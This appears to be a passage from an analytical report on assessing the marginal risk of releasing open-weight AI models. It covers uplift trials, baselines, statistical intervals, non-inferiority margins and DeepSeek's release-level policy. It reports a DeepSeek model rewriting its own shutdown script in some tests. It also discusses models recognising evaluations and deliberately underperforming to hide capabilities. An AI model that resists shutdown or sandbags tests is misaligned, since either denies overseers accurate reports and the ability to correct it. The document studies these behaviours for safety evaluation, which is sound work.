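The study mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The materials in one task did not carry over to the next, so nobody practised making a dangerous virus from start to finish.

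Participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The internet group's devices blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines show. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. The companies had switched off their safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. None of the models that Hong and colleagues list was open-weight.

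| Task | Internet only | With AI | Absolute uplift (points) | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 | 1.58 |

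(The uplift figures come from unrounded rates. The success rates for pipetting, DNA, virus and RNA follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute uplift runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, so the trial did not establish whether AI helped. Both uplift formulas are useful because they can rank tasks differently. In the table, growing cells had the largest absolute uplift, but producing a virus had a larger relative uplift.

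Among all 153 participants, the AI group and the internet group did not differ significantly on any single task, though the difference in growing cells came closest to statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

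The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. AI therefore seems to have helped people get started and get further, even though it didn't help them finish all the core work.

On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but didn't request the right ones any sooner. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand movements and text can't. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to interpret.

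Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices can do a task without AI, about 14% could do it with AI (plausible range 7% to 26%). A developer who cites the trial as proof that AI gives novices no help is misreporting it. The trial suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, but it does not rule out that AI more than doubles the success rate.

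Before the trial, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both groups did much worse, so the trial had too few successes to reliably detect a moderate effect.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants were beginners at both biology and using AI, and they had no specialised software built around the models. The tasks were also easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody had to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or join the steps together.

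Much stronger models have appeared since. CAISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was released almost four months after the trial ended.

### Three things that developers call a human baseline

A "human baseline" in a release document may be experts' scores on a quiz, the results of novices with internet access, or what an attacker can do with existing tools. The experts' scores don't show how much risk a model adds.

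The expert scores that OpenAI published beside its biology results for gpt-oss show how the model's answers compare with a specialist's, but not whether those answers would help anyone. On one virology test, Zhang and colleagues reported scores of 22% for experts, 5% for novices with only the internet and 28% for novices with AI. If a weaker model had raised the novices' score to 20%, its developer could truthfully have reported a result "below the expert baseline", even though the novices' score had quadrupled.

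Test scores can also overstate how much a model helps people. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but participants in the laboratory trial who had access to o3 completed the core tasks no more often than those who didn't.

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, found the same gap within a single study, which tested one of Amazon's models before release. The study produced 527 usable attack plans or pairs of plans from people with at most a little relevant education, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some participants had only internet search, some had the model from the start, and some used the model on a second day to revise a plan they had written without it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which the model had helped with.

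The researchers decided beforehand to count uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A developer that had looked only for expert-level answers would have warned about all four kinds of weapon. The plans existed only on paper, so the study could not show whether anyone could carry them out.

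Amazon responded by training the model further and updating its content filter, and no result in a second test exceeded the thresholds. An open-weight developer could not rely on a retest like that, because the filter would not come with the weights and users could undo the extra training.

Novices with internet access are the right baseline only if the threat is a novice, which the radicalised microbiologist described earlier is not.

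### A non-AI baseline for hacking

Someone with a search engine is a poor stand-in for a criminal hacker, who already has software and can hire help. Kapoor and colleagues name some of the software, such as fuzzers and Metasploit, but they don't estimate how much labour, time or money an attack takes. For the five-person ransom group described earlier, a full baseline would include all of these:

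| Part of the baseline | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Existing software | How far the group gets on a practice network with the tools it already has |
| Skilled labour | Which specialist the group could hire, and how much further that person would get it |
| Time | How many hours or days each stage of the attack takes |
| Cost | What the group spends on tools, computers and wages for each successful break-in |

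As an invented example, suppose the group hires a specialist for $12,000 and, with its usual tools, breaks into 6 of 20 practice networks in a week. It then replaces the specialist with a new model, spends $600 on computing and again breaks into 6. The absolute uplift in success is zero, but the cost of each break-in has fallen from $2,000 to $100, so the group could attack 20 times as many companies with the same money. A developer that reported only success rates would miss this drop in cost.

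The developer also has to define "without AI". Some security tools have AI features built in, so testers should either switch those features off or say that they left them on.

### When a developer can borrow an earlier trial

Few developers will run a laboratory trial for each release. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year to set up and run and cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of its researchers (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session.

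The METR account identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of people who can run such trials. Money may matter less, since the account puts the cost of one well-known biology benchmark at $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap, and companies could pay for trials jointly. The METR account suggests running a trial about twice a year and using quick benchmark tests in between.

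That schedule suits closed models, whose developers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. The METR account acknowledges that it does not work for releases that nobody can reverse, which include every open-weight release. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends describing how AI helps people instead of testing for statistical significance, partly because nobody currently uses such studies to make a yes-or-no decision. Publishing weights is a yes-or-no decision, so an open-weight developer needs a clearer answer before the release.

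A developer without a trial of its own can borrow an earlier one, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, users and task. Extending the result to another model takes further evidence. The developer should show that:

- The trial covered the same threat. A trial with novices in a laboratory doesn't show how much AI helps experts, or how much it helps anyone obtain materials.
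- The new model is no more capable than the models in the trial on tests of the relevant skills. The developer should test it after removing its safeguards and fine-tuning it for harm.
- The new model doesn't offer a kind of help that was missing from the trial, such as controlling laboratory equipment.
- Likely users are no better at getting help from AI than the participants were. This gets harder to show each year as people gain experience.
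- The conclusion allows for the trial's whole interval. A developer that borrows from Hong and colleagues has to accept that AI might make success 2.6 times as likely.

By these standards, someone assessing gpt-oss today could use the 2025 trial's results to assess the threat from a novice in a laboratory, because gpt-oss can't interpret photographs and, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm, was generally weaker at biology than o3, which the participants could use. The assessor would still have to assume that a model with lower test scores gives less practical help, and the trial showed that test scores are an unreliable guide to that. Going by CAISI's comparison, the developer of GLM-5.2 could not use the trial's results in this way, because its model is level with one released after the trial.

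A developer whose model is too strong for the trial's overall result to apply can still use the internet group's results. Those success rates don't depend on any model, so they go out of date much more slowly than the AI group's. The developer could recruit similar novices, give them the new model and the same tasks, and compare their results with the 6.6% who completed the core tasks without AI. This would be cheaper than a full trial but less reliable, because the two groups would come from different years and perhaps different laboratories, and participants would not have been randomly assigned to them.

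## Reporting uncertainty

Comparing a model with other models, or with people working without AI, produces a number that can be wrong for four reasons. A good document addresses each of them.

| Source of uncertainty | Why the number could be wrong | What a good document reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Other questions of the same kind would have given different scores | The number of questions, and an interval around each difference |
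| Incomplete elicitation | The testers may not have brought out the model's best performance | What they tried, what each method added, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped |
| The gap between tests and harm | Answering test questions is not the same as carrying out an attack | Which step of the attack each test represents, and any evidence that scores predict success at it |
| Change after release | Users will add tools, train the model further and run it on cheaper hardware | Which changes the developer allowed for, and which would overturn its conclusion |

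Asking more questions reduces only the sampling error. A developer could ask 10,000 questions, report a narrow interval and still be far from the real risk.

### A 2-point lead that could be 15

Suppose a new model, N, answers 62 of 100 questions correctly, and the best existing open-weight model, A, answers 60 of a different 100. N leads by 2 points. The standard error measures how much a lead like this typically varies by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula:

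*standard error of the difference = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 points*

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 13.5 points here, to each side of the estimate, so it runs from about −11.5 to +15.5. N could be 11 points worse than A at this task, or 15 points better.

Because the interval includes zero, the developer can truthfully report "no significant difference". But a small test makes that result likely even if the models differ considerably. If each model answered only 10 questions, scores of 80% and 50% would not differ significantly. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* similarly points out that recruiting fewer patients for a medical trial does not make two treatments more alike. A developer who wants to report "no significant difference" therefore has a reason to run a small test, and the result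 doesn't mean that the model adds no risk.

To narrow the interval to plus or minus 5 points, the developer needs about 730 questions per model:

*n = 1.96² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 730*

The comparison needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. Suppose that of 100 shared questions, both models get 49 right and 27 wrong, N alone gets 13 right, and A alone gets 11 right. The scores are still 62% and 60%, but neither model can get an easier set by chance. The interval for the difference shrinks to between −7.6 and +11.6 points, and narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points takes about 370 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this method generally, since it adds precision without requiring anything extra. The reduction is larger when the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

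Published intervals are often too narrow. A test may include several questions about one laboratory procedure, and a model that misunderstands the procedure will get them all wrong, so these questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. When Miller allowed for such groups in a reading test, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical methods of testing language models produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With that correction, a reported interval of plus or minus 5 points would be plus or minus about 8 to 12.5.

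A developer also has to say what its interval describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant on the first measure but not on the second. The second is what matters for risk, because attackers won't ask the test's own questions. For example, gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench rests on 52 questions. If each model had answered each question once, and the developer had ignored that both models answered the same questions, the interval for that lead would have been about plus or minus 16 points. Repeated answers and a paired comparison can narrow the interval considerably, but 52 questions are still a small sample of laboratory work.

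A test with no successes still needs an interval. A model that fails all 10 attempts at a simulated attack could have a success rate of 26%, because a model with that rate would fail 10 times in a row about 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% rate to the same standard takes 299 independent trials without a success. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Such low rates matter for open-weight models because someone who has downloaded a model can run it thousands of times and may need only one success.

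### Showing that the added risk is small

A developer who claims that a release adds little risk can test that claim directly. Medical researchers test similar claims about drugs with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a stated amount, called the margin. Under the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), researchers fix the margin in advance, and the new drug passes only if the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the drugs stays within it.

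The FDA's guidance covers whether drugs work but expressly excludes safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers both. It describes "non-inferior safety" as showing that a treatment does not lead to an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. That is very close to the claim in a marginal-risk assessment of a model.

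The table applies a margin of 5 points to N and A. N leads by 2 points in every row, and the models agree on the shared questions as often as before.

| Test | Interval for N's lead | Significant difference? | Lead shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate questions each | −11.5 to +15.5 | No | No |
| 730 separate questions each | −3 to +7 | No | No |
| 1,100 shared questions | −0.9 to +4.9 | No | Yes |
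| 5,000 shared questions | +0.6 to +3.4 | Yes | Yes |

The first three tests all show "no significant difference", but only the third supports a claim of low added risk. In the last row, N is significantly better at the dangerous task, but by less than the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a real result of this kind. The researchers measured how models' safety scores change with different kinds of agent software. One kind made a statistically significant difference, but the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero. The researchers had chosen 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and they repeated the analysis with margins of 1, 3 and 5 points.

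Failing a non-inferiority test does not prove that the added risk is large. The first test in the table fails because 100 questions are too few to rule out an increase larger than the margin. The developer has to collect more evidence before it can claim that the added risk is within the margin. If developers could support that claim by finding no significant difference, they would have an incentive to collect less evidence, because small samples often miss real differences.

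Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, defend this reversal on the grounds that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want uplift studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. They also warn against strict corrections for multiple comparisons. Such corrections make sense for rankings. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after a correction for all 36 possible pairings. In a safety assessment, the same correction can hide a real increase in risk, so Vaccaro and colleagues ask for results both with and without it.

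### Who should choose the margin

The choice of margin can decide the result. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by between 0.74 and 2.62. That range would pass a fivefold margin but fail a twofold one. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as their example of the smallest effect of concern, which seems much too high for a threat like an engineered pandemic, where even a doubling could matter.

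Statistics alone can't determine the margin. An older guideline from the European Medicines Agency requires both clinical and statistical reasons for the margin and says that no rule fits every case. Researchers don't always justify their choice. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification in 62 of 114 trials and none in 24, with too little information to judge the rest. Thirty of the trials relied on clinicians' judgement and 20 on patients'. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a wider review, found that the share of trials citing patients' values rose from 0.3% in 2014 to 20.7% in 2019.

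Patients have a say in choosing the margin because they live with the consequences. With an open-weight model, the general public lives with the consequences, while the developer benefits from a wide margin. A public body advised by specialists in the threat should therefore choose the margin before testing begins. It should state the margin as an increase in harm or in successful attacks, because a 5-point rise in a test score could correspond to a small or large increase in either. The developer would then have to explain how test points translate into that increase.

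If no public body has set a margin, the developer can publish its own in advance, with reasons that outside specialists have reviewed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep confidential registers of such plans, so that developers can commit to them without publishing sensitive details. The margin also needs a fixed starting point. If developers measured the 5 points from whichever model came out last, all ten releases in the earlier example would pass.

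### Tests that make models look alike

The European Medicines Agency warns in its draft that a non-inferiority trial too insensitive to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, so the new one is more likely to pass. An ordinary comparison doesn't have this weakness, but a poor test of an AI model can fail in the same way.

**Saturation.** A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top, as on the simple quiz described earlier. Saturation hides the new model's lead and also narrows the interval, because scores near 100% vary less. If N and A both score 97% on 100 separate questions, the interval is only plus or minus 4.7 points, so N passes with a 5-point margin. The same problem occurs when every model scores close to zero. Fixing it requires a harder test when scores are near the top and an easier one when they are near zero, because adding questions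 of the same kind does not help.

A test is contaminated when a model has seen its questions or answers in training. If the reference model has seen them, its score is too high and the new model seems to add less risk than it does. If only the new model has seen them, it seems to add more risk than it does, which is a safer mistake. Often both have seen them, which raises both scores and can saturate the test. Private questions reduce the problem. A developer that has to use public questions should check every model for contamination, including the older reference models.

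Some models can tell that they are being tested, and may then hide what they can do. If the new model does this more than the reference model, the developer will understate the added risk. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 open-weight models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found that the patterns of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary use were clearer in larger models. A new model that is larger than its reference might therefore be better at recognising a test.

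This evidence has limits. A model can contain the information that it is being tested without acting on it. The researchers also left Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, out of the main analysis, partly because those models had reportedly seen benchmark questions in training.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Kaur points out that a model that decides once to underperform can apply that decision to every answer, so asking more questions doesn't help much. Adversarial fine-tuning is more useful. Testers can reward the model for succeeding at the task, and a sudden jump in its score after a little training would suggest that it had been holding back.

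### What a larger test cannot fix

Incomplete elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, and unequal effort distorts a comparison, as with the browser in the earlier example. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions to adjust the method and keeping the rest for the final test.

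A skilled attempt to draw out dangerous behaviour can provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Kaur gives the example of a method that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as running about 4,400 prompts without finding a fault that appears once in 1,000 answers. A method that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence, however often it succeeds.

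The gap between test results and real-world harm is harder to estimate. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the risk. The laboratory trial with novices showed how written tests can overstate it. Tests can also understate the risk because they generally examine one AI tool at a time, and an attacker could combine several.

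Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks before relying on the safe task. As an example of a passing standard, they suggest that it should explain more than 25% of the variation in the others. This is a low bar, since nearly three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, and nobody can ethically run the final check against a real attack. A developer usually can't give an honest interval for the gap between the safe task and a real attack, but it can still say which way it expects the test to err, and why.

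Changes made after release mostly make a model more capable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes an experiment in which researchers filtered information about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model could still answer questions on the subject when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, so a good search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering. Even if a safeguard withstands thousands of steps of further training, removing it might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. As hardware gets cheaper, more people can run the modified model, and run it more often.

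These changes don't always increase marginal risk. If a new search tool helps N and A equally, N's lead stays the same while absolute risk rises. Testing both models before release with the best available tools would show whether those tools help N more.

### Uncertainty that informs the decision

A useful statement of uncertainty gives a range, identifies a weak assumption, or describes a finding that would change the conclusion. "All evaluations have limitations" is true of every model, so it gives a reader no reason to trust a result more or less. The examples on the right are invented.

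| General disclaimer | Statement that informs the decision |
|---|---|
| "Benchmark results may vary." | "N leads by 2 points on 1,100 shared questions, with a 95% interval of −0.9 to +4.9. The margin was 5 points." |
| "Further elicitation could reveal additional capabilities." | "Scores were still rising by 3 points a week when fine-tuning stopped, so the final score is probably too low." |
| "Tests may not reflect real-world use." | "The conclusion assumes that novices cannot grow the virus without hands-on training. No test examined this." |
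| "We will continue to monitor risks." | "If better tools let the model complete the simulated attack in 1 of 20 attempts, the conclusion no longer holds." |

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss contains both general and specific caveats. Wallace and colleagues caution that their results "are noisy", which by itself doesn't help anyone decide. But they also list steps they didn't take that a stronger attacker might. Their hacking exercises included no real, previously unknown software flaws, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A reader can judge how much each omission matters, and another team can test its effect.

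They also say that the error from the unequal set-ups probably favours gpt-oss. Random error makes some of their intervals several points wide. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to say whether two models are comparable, but they don't specify how large a difference would have mattered.

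## Stating when the weights would be withheld

A withholding condition is a developer's promise, made before testing, to stop or delay publication of the weights if a particular result turns up. A developer can name a finding that would change its conclusion without making this promise.

Suppose a developer has a model attempt 20 simulated break-ins. If the model succeeds once, the developer writes that its abilities are limited. If it succeeds 8 times, the developer writes that the model is in line with progress across the field, and if it succeeds 18 times, that the model will be very valuable to defenders. In all three cases the developer publishes the weights. The testing may be excellent, and readers can still learn something from the score, but they learn nothing from the decision to release because no score would have changed it.

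A condition written after the tests is no better, since the developer can draw the line just above whatever score it got.

### The parts of a condition

A usable condition has five parts. The examples on the right are invented and concern the five-person ransom group described earlier.

| Part | Too vague to apply | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable finding | "Unacceptable cyber risk" | The model, with its refusals removed and after fine-tuning for hacking, takes control of the data on a practice network it has never seen |
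| Threshold fixed before testing | "Significant capability" | A success rate of 5% per attempt, published a month before the tests |
| Named decision-maker | "We" | A safety board of five, two of them from outside the company |
| Consequence | "Appropriate measures" | The weights stay private, though the company may still offer the model online |
| Rule for revisiting | "Regular review" | The board may reconsider after three months, on new tests, and must publish its reasons |

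The wording of the threshold matters as much as the number. Suppose a developer sets its limit at a 5% success rate, and the model fails all 20 of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 14% would do that about 5% of the time, so the developer can't rule out a rate well above its limit. If the condition is "we will withhold the weights if tests show a rate above 5%", the developer publishes. If it is "we will publish only if tests show a rate below 5%", the developer doesn't publish, and would need 59 failures in a row to show a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The second wording is safer because published weights can't be recalled. It also prevents the developer from publishing if it skips the test.

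A threshold should also make sense when converted into an amount of harm. Even a 5% success rate gives a group that attacks 20 companies a 64% chance of getting into at least one.

The rule for revisiting can reverse only a decision to withhold. A developer that withholds a model can publish it later, when defences have improved or it has passed better tests. If the developer publishes too early, a stricter rule the following month can protect against the next model but not the one already published.

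### DeepSeek's three levels

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues correctly wrote that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specific to open weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did so on December 3, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks posted in the transparency centre on its website. The file was gone the next day, as the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The article relied on copies that other people had saved and gave no reason for the removal.

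DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or important decision-makers. Concordia AI and Z.AI, by contrast, left loss of control off their list for open-weight models.

DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight models and the world's leading closed models. It makes this comparison separately in each area and doesn't count the model's overall ranking, according to the Beijing News report by 赵 (2026), *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*. This prevents a deficit in hacking from hiding a lead in virology, as it could if the results were averaged.

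The result puts the model at one of three levels. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a report from the technology site Zhidongxi, gives the fullest account of the duties at each level.

| Level | Where the model stands in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Complete the routine evaluation |
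| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference set | Carry out a red-line analysis; apply mitigations strictly, preferring those that still work after release; test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release; get the ethics committee's explicit approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference set | Carry out a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, recorded internally, between the remaining risk and the red line; get the committee's approval |

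A single L3 result in any area triggers the strictest rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek approves online access separately, so it can offer a model through its website while keeping the weights private.

A red line marks a risk that the developer treats as intolerable. DeepSeek takes its five red lines across the four areas from the second version of the general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines each red line by where people run the model, who or what could cause the harm, and what the model makes possible.

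For every harm it identifies, DeepSeek says it will record five items:

- how severe the harm would be
- how likely it is
- how uncertain the estimate is, and why
- the model's marginal contribution
- its cumulative contribution

The last two appear to match the two figures in the ten-release example: the gain over the previous model and the gain over the starting point. Few developers have promised to track both.

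If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead and may pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技). Approval at L2 and L3 rests with a new ethics committee of at least seven people, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the teams they come from: management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations. The committee can invite outside experts when needed.

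Every general-purpose release will also come with a model card. The card will include technical details, the licence and a description of the training data, and it must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy. It must name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and give the reasons for the release.

### Testing without the service's safeguards

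DeepSeek will test candidates for open release without its service-level safeguards, the filters on its own servers, because these don't come with the weights. 程 lists this test among the duties at L2. But it applies to every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish, according to both TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and 刘's report for the financial newspaper Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). The wider reading makes more sense, since people who download an L1 model don't get the filters either.

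A model can behave very differently without its provider's guardrails. In November, Concordia AI published an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 that DeepSeek had commissioned. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of Concordia AI's tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

Switching off the server's filters falls far short of testing what an attacker could do, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Those refusals can hide its capabilities, as they did in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss. To place a model at the right level, DeepSeek would also have to remove the refusals and fine-tune the model for harm, then do the same to the open-weight reference models.

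DeepSeek evaluates, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 illustrates the second step with deception, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is sensible for loss of control, but a lack of inclination shouldn't earn a model much credit for misuse, because a user can fine-tune the inclination into it.

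The third question has few good answers for open weights. DeepSeek's safeguards in this channel include filtering the training data, safety training, a model card, and licence terms that forbid harmful uses, but a determined attacker can get round most of them. DeepSeek is therefore right to prefer measures that survive release, though this leaves the committee with few options.

### What outsiders could check

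The boundary between L1 and L2 is the easiest to check. After the release, both the new model and its open-weight reference are on public download sites, so anyone can run them on the same tests. If DeepSeek placed a model at L1 in hacking and outsiders found that it beat every earlier open model, they could show that DeepSeek had made a mistake or used a weak test, but only after the weights were out. For the check to be fair, DeepSeek would also need to name the reference models and tests it used.

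The boundary between L2 and L3 is harder to test because outsiders can use the closed reference models only with their safeguards on, and refusals would make those models seem weaker than they are. If DeepSeek faces the same obstacle in its own tests, it would err on the side of caution by rating its own model L3 too early.

The safety margin is the weakest part of the policy. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full margin analyses. 程 also leaves open how to quantify the margin. Suppose the red line for hacking is a 20% success rate on a simulated attack, and DeepSeek measures 16%, give or take 6 points. The estimate is 4 points below the line, but the true rate could be 22%. Experts could disagree about whether the model passes, and DeepSeek wouldn't have to publish their arguments.

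A better rule would require the whole interval to lie below the red line, with extra room for capabilities the testers failed to elicit. DeepSeek could publish such a rule without disclosing any test questions. At present, readers of an L3 model card could learn that DeepSeek judged the margin sufficient, and perhaps a summary of why, but couldn't work out what margin would have been too small.

A related problem is that the committee's members come from inside the company, including the product and operations teams, and outside experts attend only by invitation. Naming a body with the power to refuse a release is still better than leaving the decision to an unnamed "we", and ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. But L1 releases don't need the committee's approval, so whoever assigns the level also determines whether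 the committee has to approve a release.

### L1 moves with the best open model

A model's marginal risk depends on what else exists. For example, a model might score 62 on a hacking test when its developer has set a red line at 60. These figures and the others are invented.

| | Best open-weight model | Closed frontier | Level of the 62-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 60 | L3 |
| In one year | 58 | 75 | L2 |
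| In two years | 65 | 85 | L1 |

DeepSeek could not publish the model's weights today, but in two years it could publish the same weights after a routine evaluation, even though the model would still be above the red line. This is because another developer would have published a 65-point model by then, and a red-line analysis is required only starting at L2.

Such shifts could happen much faster than in the table. If the leading open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, as they were in mid-2026, today's L3 capability will be standard for open-weight models in about half a year. Unless a red line stops the model at L2, the L3 rule mostly delays the release.

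DeepSeek can also move the boundary by itself. If the committee approves a large L2 model and DeepSeek publishes it, that model may become the strongest open-weight reference. Because the levels are based on test scores, a smaller version that scores one point less would then be L1, even if it runs on a laptop and so gives far more people access to the capability.

L1 does have a reasonable basis, since withholding a model achieves little when attackers can download a better one and run it at a similar cost. DeepSeek could keep L1's benefit and fix most of the problem by checking every model against the red lines, which would take a paragraph for a weak model. It could also set a limit on the cumulative contribution it promises to record, since recording the figure doesn't prevent anything by itself. For example, a model could move from L1 to L2 once open models had gained a set number of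 points since a fixed date.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued in June for judging the risk of Chinese AI systems "in absolute terms", by what they can do as well as how far behind they are. Some of its concerns, such as the Chinese state's use of these systems, fall well outside this policy, but the point applies to L1 because a model can trail the best open-weight model and still be dangerous.

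### Other developers' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets an absolute rule that a model reaching "High" capability must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. Filters and account closures don't work on downloaded weights, so in practice High is the limit for open release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against that limit after training it to perform harmful tasks, which is a tougher test than removing the server's filters. The threshold is the weak part of the rule because OpenAI hasn't published the scores that count as High and has said it is rewriting the framework.

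Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, set the clearest consequences. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, Meta classed it as high risk and would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, Meta would stop development. Both rules applied to open and closed models. However, Meta gave no figure for significant help, and "uniquely" implies a comparison with whatever else is available, so a second model with the same dangerous ability would not be unique. In 2026 Meta replaced the document with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so a rater can't apply the 2025 wording to Meta's newer models.

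Amazon's 2025 framework comes closest to stating a finding that someone could measure. Its threshold for CBRN weapons is expert-level instruction that gives a non-expert material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, and enables that person to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Gupta and colleagues quantified part of this threshold with a 10% rule in their study of an Amazon model. But "reliably" makes the threshold very high, since a model that raised a novice's chance of success from almost nothing to one in ten would not meet it. And if "tools" includes other companies' open-weight models, the threshold shifts much as L1 does.

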